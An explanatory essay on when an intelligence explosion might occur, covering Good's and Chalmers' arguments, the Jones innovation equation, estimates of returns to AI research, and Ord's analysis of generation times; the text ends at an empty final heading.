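# When an intelligence explosion might occur, and how interacting technologies would set its timing

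## What an intelligence explosion is and which dates are in question

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems help build better AI systems, causing machine capabilities to rise fast and at an increasing rate. The idea is about sixty years old and was a thought experiment for most of that time. AI companies now use their own models heavily for the coding in AI research, and economists have begun to measure how much a better model speeds up work on the next one. Forecasts of when an explosion might begin differ by decades, partly because people read the evidence differently and partly because they use the term for different events.

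### Good's argument and the gap in it

The standard argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then a costlier one with that of a baby, which people would educate, teach about its own construction and ask to design a larger and far more economical machine. An "explosive development in science" would follow. Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he gave the idea the form that later writers quote:

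1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first step is a definition, and the second is hard to deny. The third follows if humans built the first such machine, because that machine is the best they could design and it designs better than they do, so it can design a machine better than itself. The fourth does not follow, because each new machine might be only slightly better than the last, and the first three steps don't establish how long each new design takes.

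The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), rebuilt the argument more carefully and found that it rests on what he named the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this could fail, the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, the second is 5 per cent more intelligent than the first, the third is 2.5 per cent more intelligent than the second, and so on without end. Every machine designs a better one, as the third step requires, but multiplying the gains together shows that no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the people who made the first.

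Even if the gains never shrink, progress need not accelerate. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent better than the last and takes a year to build, machines improve by 10 per cent a year for as long as the process lasts. For that rate to rise, the gains must get bigger or the generations shorter. Chalmers argued for shorter generations by adding a premise that machines beyond human level would run on hardware much faster than ours, so later steps would take less time than the first.

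There are ordinary reasons to expect shrinking gains. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and the wait between catches grows from minutes to days. He concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly object to Good's inference. They argue that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if research runs into a bottleneck, an input so hard to replace that its scarcity limits progress however abundant the others are. These objections leave an explosion possible, but it would not "unquestionably" follow, as Good claimed. Whether it would depends on quantities that have to be measured.

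### What there is to measure

AI companies use computing power, or compute, in three main ways. Training compute is used to build a model, experiment compute to test researchers' ideas, most of which never reach a product, and inference compute to run the finished model for customers. Experiment compute can be the largest of the three. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. An AI that does research needs inference compute to think and experiment compute to test its ideas, and a company can run short of one while it has plenty of the other.

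Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. An algorithm that reaches the same level with half the compute is twice as efficient. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms have led to a 700-fold reduction since 2019 in the compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from that year.

A feedback loop is a chain of effects in which an output becomes an input to producing more of itself. Interest left in a savings account, for example, joins the balance and earns more interest. Most technologies are part of some such loop, so the existence of one in AI proves little. The loop's strength matters more, and economists express it with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. If 10 per cent more fertiliser gives a farmer 4 per cent more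 wheat, the elasticity of wheat to fertiliser is 0.4. AI progress accelerates by itself when a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1 per cent, after counting every effect around the loop.

### Three shapes of growth

The savings account lies exactly on the border. A balance that is 1 per cent larger earns 1 per cent more interest, so the balance doubles at equal intervals, which is exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every 10 years is four times its starting size after 20 years and about a thousand times after 100. Exponential growth can be quick or slow. Thorstad points out that a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years even with a doubling every two years.

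Growth is faster than exponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes 10 years, the second 5, the third 3⅓ and the fourth 2½, so that each takes 10 years divided by its place in the sequence. The thousandfold rise then takes about 29 years instead of 100. But the total time grows without limit as doublings are added, so the quantity is still finite at every date.

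Now halve the interval each time, so that the doublings take 10 years, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. The sum is

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 20.

Infinitely many doublings finish within 20 years. The curve that does this is

size after *t* years = starting size ÷ (1 − *t*/20),

which has doubled at year 10, quadrupled at year 15, grown eightfold by year 17.5, and at year 20 asks for a division by zero. This is a finite-time singularity. Mathematicians call the curve hyperbolic, and according to Thorstad it is the most common model of an intelligence explosion. In the version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. An older version, which Chalmers quotes from a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, has computing speed double after two years, then after one year, then six months, with the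 whole series over in four years.

No physical quantity can grow to infinity. In the 20-year example, the thirtieth doubling would have to take about six tenths of a second, which is too short to train a model or build a chip factory. The date on which such a formula reaches infinity is better read as a date by which the formula must have stopped being true. Physical limits or a scarce input will constrain growth long before then, though Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are near the physical limits, which would leave a good deal of room for growth first.

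The last two series also start with the same two doublings, the first taking 10 years and the second 5. For those 15 years, an observer counting doublings could not tell growth that merely speeds up from growth heading for a singularity.

### Which event a date refers to

Many recent forecasts use milestones from the *AI Futures Model* (2025) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that simulates the automation of AI research. The table lists four of these milestones alongside the economists' definition of self-sustaining acceleration.

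| Event | What has to be true | Definition from |
|---|---|---|
| AI that automates coding ("Automated Coder") | It can replace the whole coding staff of a project building advanced AI | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI researcher | It can take over all of AI research and make the human researchers obsolete | AI Futures Project |
| AI that can do all desk work | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
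| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Superintelligence | At virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional | AI Futures Project |

The researcher differs from the coder in having research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A company could automate all its programming and still need people to decide what the programs should test. Definitions of the coder also differ. The "superhuman coder" in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, must do the work 30 times faster than the company's best engineer, so it would arrive later than a coder that only has to make the company's programmers unnecessary.

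"Automates" can also be defined in different ways. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposes measuring automation by what would happen if people were removed. Farming today would produce nothing without them, however good the tractors are. In her terms, a field reaches adequacy when machines can first make any progress in it alone, parity when removing the machines would hurt more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would help, as it already would for anyone trying to win chess games at low cost. For AI research, she expects roughly three years between adequacy and supremacy. She notes that among people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast.

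"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is an even looser term, popularly used for something close to the desk-work milestone. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By January 2026, one commentator was claiming that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met that definition. Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, arguing, among other things, that the model could not run a vending machine at a profit.

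Cunningham and colleagues define their terms more strictly than most. They use "R&D automatability" to mean that AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. They add that companies may still employ the humans because of regulation or slow adoption. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which can literally happen only in a model. In their scheme, self-sustaining acceleration is the event that could have a calendar date.

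These events also don't have to come in the order of the table. Progress could slow down even after a superhuman researcher arrives, if ideas run out faster than the AI gets better at finding them. Acceleration could also start while people still do part of the research, since it depends on how strongly progress responds to better AI, regardless of who does the work. Acceleration could also be limited to tasks with easily checked answers, such as software and mathematics, which Cunningham and colleagues think is more likely in the near term than a broader acceleration. Chalmers made a related point earlier, that the ability that improves itself might be programming, and that the abilities people care about will explode with it only to the extent that they are correlated with it.

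### The wait and what follows

Even after choosing an event to date, such as superintelligence, the time until it happens has two parts. The first is the time until the feedback loop is strong enough, and the second is the time the loop then takes to reach superintelligence, or wherever it stops. Chalmers included both in his premises. Human-level AI would arrive "before long", meaning within centuries, and each later stage would follow "soon after", meaning within decades.

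Two forecasters can both predict superintelligence in 2035 but disagree about the path to it. One might expect AI to take over coding in 2034 and superintelligence to follow a year later, while the other expects AI to take over coding in 2028 and superintelligence to take another seven years. If AI does take over coding in 2028 and superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the second forecast is still on track, but the first was wrong about both when AI would take over coding and how long superintelligence would take after that.

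Forecasters have a fair amount of evidence about how long it will be before an intelligence explosion starts. They can extend trends in test scores, computing power and spending. The AI Futures Project starts from the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI can complete with a stated reliability. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated in September 2026 that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but was getting stronger.

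Estimating the second span requires knowing how quickly ideas become harder to find, how fast an AI's research taste improves, and how much each advance must wait for experiments. These are harder to observe, and small disagreements about them change the estimate a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project assume different rates of improvement in research taste. Putting Lifland's rate into Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, with nothing else changed, lengthens the passage from automated coding to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. Opinions in the wider debate differ much more. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from 80,000 Hours, describes one camp that expects an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, driven by better algorithms, and another that expects a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years, driven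 mainly by chips and robots. Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures Project's model less for this span than for the wait, which seems right because nobody has yet observed a period in which AI did all of the research.

The two spans are not independent, because the loop is already running before the automated coder arrives. AI that makes researchers a little faster brings that date a little closer. The rapid progress in the second span can also stop early. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the software until another part that it cannot improve limits progress. Some runs of the AI Futures Project's model go from superhuman researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others the explosion fizzles out and superintelligence arrives only after computing power grows.

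People can lengthen either span on purpose. Chalmers qualified each of his premises with the phrase "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of desire to go on, or active prevention. Some of this is already affecting the supply of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by *The Economist* of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026. A forecast of what AI could do if nobody got in the way will therefore tend to give an earlier date than a forecast of what will happen, and forecasters do not always specify which they mean.

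## AI that improves its own software

An AI system's software is everything that improves the system without adding chips. This includes training algorithms, fine-tuning after the main training run, synthetic data, and methods that let a model use more compute while it answers, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. All of this is code and data, so an AI can work on it without robots or factories. Forethought expects AI to take over software research before chip design or manufacturing, partly because AI companies have direct access to the workflows they want to automate and can generate the training data themselves.

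### Once round the loop

The software loop has four steps:

1. AI does research. It proposes a change to a training algorithm, writes the code and runs an experiment.
2. Some of the changes work, so algorithmic efficiency rises.
3. The company trains its next model on the same chips. Its compute now goes further, so the new model is more capable, or the company can run more copies of it, or both.
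4. The better or more numerous AI researchers go back to the first step.

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers, and one of them finds a change that halves the compute needed both to train and to run a model. The company can now run 2,000 researchers of the same quality, or train a model that would previously have taken twice the compute. In the simplest mathematical model of this feedback loop, the two options are equivalent, although 2,000 ordinary researchers may not make the same progress as 1,000 better ones.

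### The Jones equation

That mathematics comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published a model of innovation in 1995. For AI software it reads

rate of improvement = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β).

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *L* is research labour, the amount of research work going on at any time.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the improvement. If λ is 0.5, they produce only 41 per cent more, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

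The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed staff improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes a fixed staff 41 per cent longer than the one before. There is good reason to think β is above 0. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicate text from web training data, which makes training more efficient but can only be discovered once. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady progress takes ever more research in industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors.

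AI companies have so far kept up by hiring people and buying chips. Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips supply twice as much AI labour, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives

rate of improvement = *A*^λ × *A*^(1−β) = *A*^(1+λ−β),

and dividing by *A* turns this into a percentage growth rate:

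growth rate = *A*^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, so progress accelerates without more people or chips. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, progress continues but keeps slowing.

Forecasters usually write the comparison as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, which puts the threshold at 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce. If *r* is above 1, doubling cumulative effort therefore more than doubles the workforce, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last.

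### How much depends on r

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. If β = 0.5 and the first doubling takes one year, three values of λ give the following results.

| λ | *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | About 7 per cent longer | 14 years | Never |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | About 7 per cent shorter | 7.5 years | After about 15 years |
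| 1 | 2 | About 29 per cent shorter | 3.3 years | After about 3.4 years |

The third doubling takes about 14 months with *r* at 0.8 and 10 months with *r* at 1.2. Ordinary noise in the data could hide that difference, even though the loop slows down forever at 0.8 and diverges at 1.2.

Above the threshold, an error of 0.1 in *r* can still shift the date by more than a decade. With β at 0.5, the formula reaches infinity after 29 years if *r* is 1.1, 15 years if it is 1.2 and 10 years if it is 1.3.

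The date depends on the length of the first doubling and on β, as well as on *r*. All the times in the table scale with the first doubling, so if that took three months instead of a year, the loop with *r* at 1.2 would diverge in less than four years. With β at 0.25 and λ at 0.3, *r* is still 1.2, but each doubling is only about 3 per cent shorter than the last, and the formula takes 29 years to diverge if the first doubling takes a year.

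Software can't improve forever, and Forethought guesses that training efficiency could rise by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. About five of them come from comparing an AI at the level of top human experts, which might take 10^29 arithmetic operations to train, with a human, whose learning takes roughly 10^24. The other seven are a guess, with very wide uncertainty, at how far software could go beyond the human brain. A trillionfold gain is 40 doublings. In the example, those take about 209 years with *r* at 0.8 and 14 years with *r* at 1.2. With *r* at 2 they take 3.4 years, but the last doubling would have to happen in under a minute. The equation omits the time needed to train a new state-of-the-art model, which Forethought puts at about three months.

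### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, over a period in which both grew steadily. If efficiency and inputs both tripled each year, *r* was 1.

Tadepalli collects the main results. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives 0.83 based on the history of computer chess, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares the pace of efficiency gains in several areas of AI with the growth of research inputs, and gives a range of 1 to 4. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives 1.2, with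 a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges span 1. The only central value below 1 comes from chess programs, which are very different from language models.

Much of the spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for language models ranging from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to 10 times a year, for all software improvements together. If research inputs triple each year, the low estimate gives an *r* of about 0.4 and the high one gives 2.1. These estimates come from years in which companies kept adding compute, and *r* could be lower for a company limited to the chips it already had.

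Forethought considers acceleration from software alone about 50 per cent likely once AI does all the research, leaving aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. Davidson and Houlden thought software improvements were about 60 per cent likely to compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about 20 per cent likely to compress more than ten years into that time. The 60 per cent estimate can be higher than the 50 per cent one because automation brings a jump in research labour even when *r* is below 1, in which case progress would be very fast at first and slow down later.

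### How strong the loop is now

Replacing *L* with *A* describes a company in which AI does all the research. In 2026 people still do a good deal of it, so when efficiency doubles, research effort rises by less than double. To allow for this, Cunningham and colleagues split the loop into three elasticities and derive the condition

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

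In the simple equation, the other two terms multiply to exactly 1, so the outcome depends only on *r*, the return to research.

To put numbers into the condition, the paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. It sets the return to research at 1, based on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and data showing that research staff and compute have also roughly tripled each year. For the effect of efficiency on capability, it uses 6.5, the slope of a line through Epoch's data on models' scores and training compute. At that slope, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, and the paper assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same number.

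They found almost no evidence for the remaining quantity, the effect of capability on research effort, so they calculated how large it would have to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if moving from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15 per cent more productive. A doubling of efficiency comes with a gain of 4.5 points, and 15 per cent a point compounds over that gain to roughly a doubling of research effort. This is the same condition as in the Jones equation, expressed on a different scale.

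For comparison, they estimate how much each point has raised engineers' productivity so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in 2026 with the documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model, its engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold of 15 per cent. Meeting the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

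The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average for the period. The fourfold figure is the engineers' own impression, and Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely an overestimate. It also covers only engineers' work, while research output depends on compute as well. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point. On the other hand, the gain per point may have risen over the 16 points, with the most recent point adding much more than the first. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

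The 15 per cent is uncertain too, because it depends on *r*. If *r* were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent and a real fourfold gain would cross it. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, *r* is below 1 and the threshold is above 15 per cent, unless algorithms have also started improving faster. The finding that the loop is still too weak is therefore plausible, but it depends on a return to research close to 1.

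### Narrow and broad capabilities

An AI can speed up its own development only through the abilities that AI research requires. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad capabilities that determine what AI contributes to the economy. Narrow capabilities could therefore accelerate even if broad ones did not.

Faster software progress will accelerate broad capabilities only if efficiency gains keep improving them. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the pace of improvement by 1.2 per cent, so that software progress accelerates. Broad capabilities will still not accelerate if the effect of efficiency on them shrinks by more than 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency. That could happen if ordinary scaling makes AI superhuman at optimising algorithms, while progress in other work depends on data that companies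 do not have.

The separation may not last. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system working to raise a benchmark score that discovers an algorithm that can learn from very few examples and keep learning after release. Such a discovery would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

Software progress can also be uneven. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, reducing that process's compute use to zero would only double overall efficiency. A growth spurt can end because the part AI can't improve limits further gains, or because the part it is improving reaches a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. AI is likely to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and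 least where checking takes many, such as in designing new model architectures.

### Capability and efficiency

In the Jones equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model instead divides progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. An AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, because he treats higher quality and lower compute use as interchangeable within a single task.

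If AI becomes more efficient but can't do any new tasks, its labour becomes almost free on the tasks it can do, and progress depends on how fast people do the rest. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour would raise research output at most about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90 per cent of them.

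If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to run all of them. The company then has a fixed number of AI researchers, whose progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs a return above 1 for both. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth into a factor of about 2.5 a year. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running open models that reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, which is close to the measure the model requires. The rest goes to estimates of training efficiency, one of which implies growth of only about 9 per cent a year. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and the ratio of the two growth rates gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

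The return for capability is 3.45, which looks much safer. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. He then estimates how research work is divided between short and long tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. The 60 per cent figure comes from just 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours, so applying it to research projects that last months is a large extrapolation. Even so, if he used the lowest value he considers for the spread of task lengths and changed nothing else, the capability return would still be about 1.4.

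Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different set of plausible inputs:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so AI progress accelerates by itself | 49 per cent |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37 per cent |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7 per cent |
| Neither above 1 | 7 per cent |

He warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence and the data are poor. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely constraint, since it had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. The pace of efficiency progress affects the result more than everything else combined. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest.

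His model leaves out the compute needed to run experiments, and in it the share of tasks that AI can do never quite reaches 100 per cent. If an AI were better than any human at choosing what research to try, the model would count it only as more efficient, and so could understate an explosion that came from that better judgement.

The 49 per cent is compatible with the calculation that the loop is currently too weak. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a more capable model adds to research at the present level of automation, while Tadepalli asks what happens in the long run if research keeps improving capability and efficiency at past rates without additional people or chips. The loop could fall short of the threshold in 2026 and still cross it later as AI takes over a larger share of the work.

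## How the length of one improvement cycle limits the speed

In the Jones equation, research labour rises at the same moment as efficiency. In practice, a company that finds a better training algorithm has to test it, train a model with it and deploy that model, which can take months. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this delay largely determines whether growth can approach infinity by a definite date, and that economists' models of AI progress have neglected it.

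### Generation time

Ord calls the time that one trip round the feedback loop takes the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He compares the loop to a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are often too short to hear, and an equation for smooth growth describes the noise well enough, but the steps in AI research can last months or years.

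Suppose each cycle takes exactly six months, and the gains get bigger every time. The first cycle multiplies capability by 2, the second by 4, the third by 8, and so on. After six cycles, or three years, capability has risen by a factor of

2 × 4 × 8 × 16 × 32 × 64 = 2,097,152.

Six months later the factor is 268 million. But by any date the company has completed a finite number of cycles, and each one multiplied capability by a finite number, so capability is still finite, however large the gain per cycle.

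Now suppose every cycle only doubles capability, but takes half as long as the one before. If the first cycle lasts 6 months, the next ones last 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into 12 months.

| Completed cycles | Six-month cycles, gains of 2, 4, 8, … | Halving cycles, gain of 2 each time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times the start, after 1 year | 4 times, after 9 months |
| 6 | About 2 million times, after 3 years | 64 times, after 11.8 months |
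| 20 | About 10^63 times, after 10 years | About 1 million times, 30 seconds before the year ends |
| Infinitely many | Never | After 12 months |

The company whose cycles halve in length each time gains far less per cycle, but only its curve becomes vertical. To follow that curve, it would have to complete its twentieth round of research, training and testing in about 30 seconds.

Ord proves that capability in such a model reaches infinity at a finite date only if two conditions hold. The lengths of all the cycles must add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and capability must eventually pass every finite level if the cycles go on forever. The second condition is easy to meet, since adding the same small amount in every cycle is enough. The Zeno condition is much harder to meet. For example, cycles of 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on shrink towards zero, but too slowly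 for their total length to be finite. If cycles can never be shorter than some minimum, even a single day, capability can't reach infinity by any finite date, however large the gains in each cycle.

The same thing happens when a delay is added to the Jones equation itself. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes AI labour depend on the efficiency that the company had reached a fixed time earlier. Within any period as long as the delay, the workforce depends only on progress made before that period began, so efficiency can rise by only a finite amount. In the paper's illustration, which sets the returns to research at about 1.39, efficiency reaches infinity after about 17 months without a delay, but never does with a three-month delay. Growth is still extremely fast, because the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace,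 software that is a thousand times as efficient as at the start becomes a million times as efficient 6.4 months later, and a trillion times as efficient after another 6.4 months.

### Accelerating growth with no end date

In many models of an intelligence explosion, including the Jones equation when AI does all the research, the rate of improvement is proportional to capability raised to some power. Whenever growth in these models is faster than exponential, the curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning that capability grows without limit as a particular date approaches.

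Ord shows that this result depends on making the rate a power of *A*. If the rate is proportional to *A* × log *A* instead, capability grows doubly exponentially, meaning its logarithm grows exponentially. It overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite at every date. This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they benefit slightly from each other's work. In equations for smooth growth, such cases occupy a narrow zone between exponential and singular growth, and duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily push progress out of it. Once cycles have a minimum length, however, growth of this general kind occurs whenever the gains grow fast enough from one cycle to the next, so Ord considers it the default form of explosive growth.

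This makes it risky to read a date off a curve. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continues, capability after *t* months is *e*^(0.05*t*²) times its starting level, which grows more than a thousandfold in a year but never reaches a singularity. Suppose a forecaster assumes that the curve is hyperbolic and fits it to growth rates of 20 per cent at the end of month two and 30 per cent at the end of month three. The fitted curve reaches infinity about two months later, when the real one has reached only about 3.5 times its starting level.

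More measurements would be of limited help in predicting a singularity, because whether a curve has an asymptote depends on its whole future path. Slow growth over one stretch can be offset by faster growth later. An elasticity above 1 means that progress is accelerating now, but it is only limited evidence that a singularity lies ahead. Ord would also look at how the elasticity is changing, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. Forecasters can more reliably predict when capability will reach a finite level, such as a thousandfold gain, because that depends only on the curve up to that level.

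An asymptote can also come from the choice of measure. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in every 100 hours of work, then one in every 1,000, and finally none. The average time between mistakes has gone to infinity, but reliability has only risen to 100 per cent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task that METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

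### What fills a software cycle

A software cycle consists of experiments, a training run, testing and deployment. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts a state-of-the-art training run at about three months and the gap between frontier releases at one to two years, with research filling most of the remaining time. Epoch AI gives a shorter gap of less than seven months between frontier training runs, presumably because it counts runs at every company. It also notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement.

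Release dates are an imperfect guide to generation time. A company can use a new model for its own research before selling it, so the next improvement cycle can begin before the release date. Ord proposes requiring leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

Training runs have been getting longer, which is the opposite of what a singularity requires. Epoch AI found that training time for the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. There is an economic limit to this, which Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* derives from the cost of starting early. A run that starts later can use better algorithms and chips, so a shorter run can overtake one that is already under way. If the combined improvement has a continuous growth rate *g*, a run of length *L* that must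 finish on a given date achieves a result proportional to

*L* × *e*^(−*gL*),

which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. With algorithms improving threefold a year and the computing power that a dollar buys growing 1.35-fold, *g* is about 1.4 a year and the best length is 8.6 months. On the trend since 2020, training runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

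The same formula implies that acceleration would give companies a reason to shorten their runs. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every month, the best length would fall to about six weeks.

When a training algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. Forethought estimates that efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. One more doubling would halve the training time too, so the cycle would be twice as fast after about six doublings instead of five. Shortening training this way requires splitting the work across many chips. If companies can't do that, retraining could slow progress much more.

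Retraining slows progress more if automation arrives suddenly, before training runs have had time to shrink. Forethought modelled this in a spreadsheet. It starts when AI takes over all AI research, with software already improving about ten times faster than in 2025. The table gives the number of months until the formula reaches infinity.

| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First training run lasts 30 days | First training run lasts 100 days |
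|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

All of these versions reach infinity because none has a minimum cycle length. Even in the versions that include retraining, the company trains its AI continuously, and each day's training immediately makes the AI a better researcher. The table is therefore more useful for showing how much retraining delays progress than for predicting when that progress ends.

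Other parts of the cycle have their own limits. AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but faster coding doesn't shorten a training run that takes a week. Testing can take longer as AI produces more results for people to check. Ord expects each part of the cycle to have some minimum length, even if AI greatly shortens that part.

If so, an explosion would go through several phases. Suppose that every cycle doubles capability, and that AI shortens the cycle from a year to a month but can't shorten it further. Annual growth would rise from twofold to about 4,000-fold. Capability would then keep growing exponentially at that rate until improvements began to run out. A forecaster who extrapolated from the period of rising growth rates could predict a singularity just before the rate leveled off.

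### Finite but very fast

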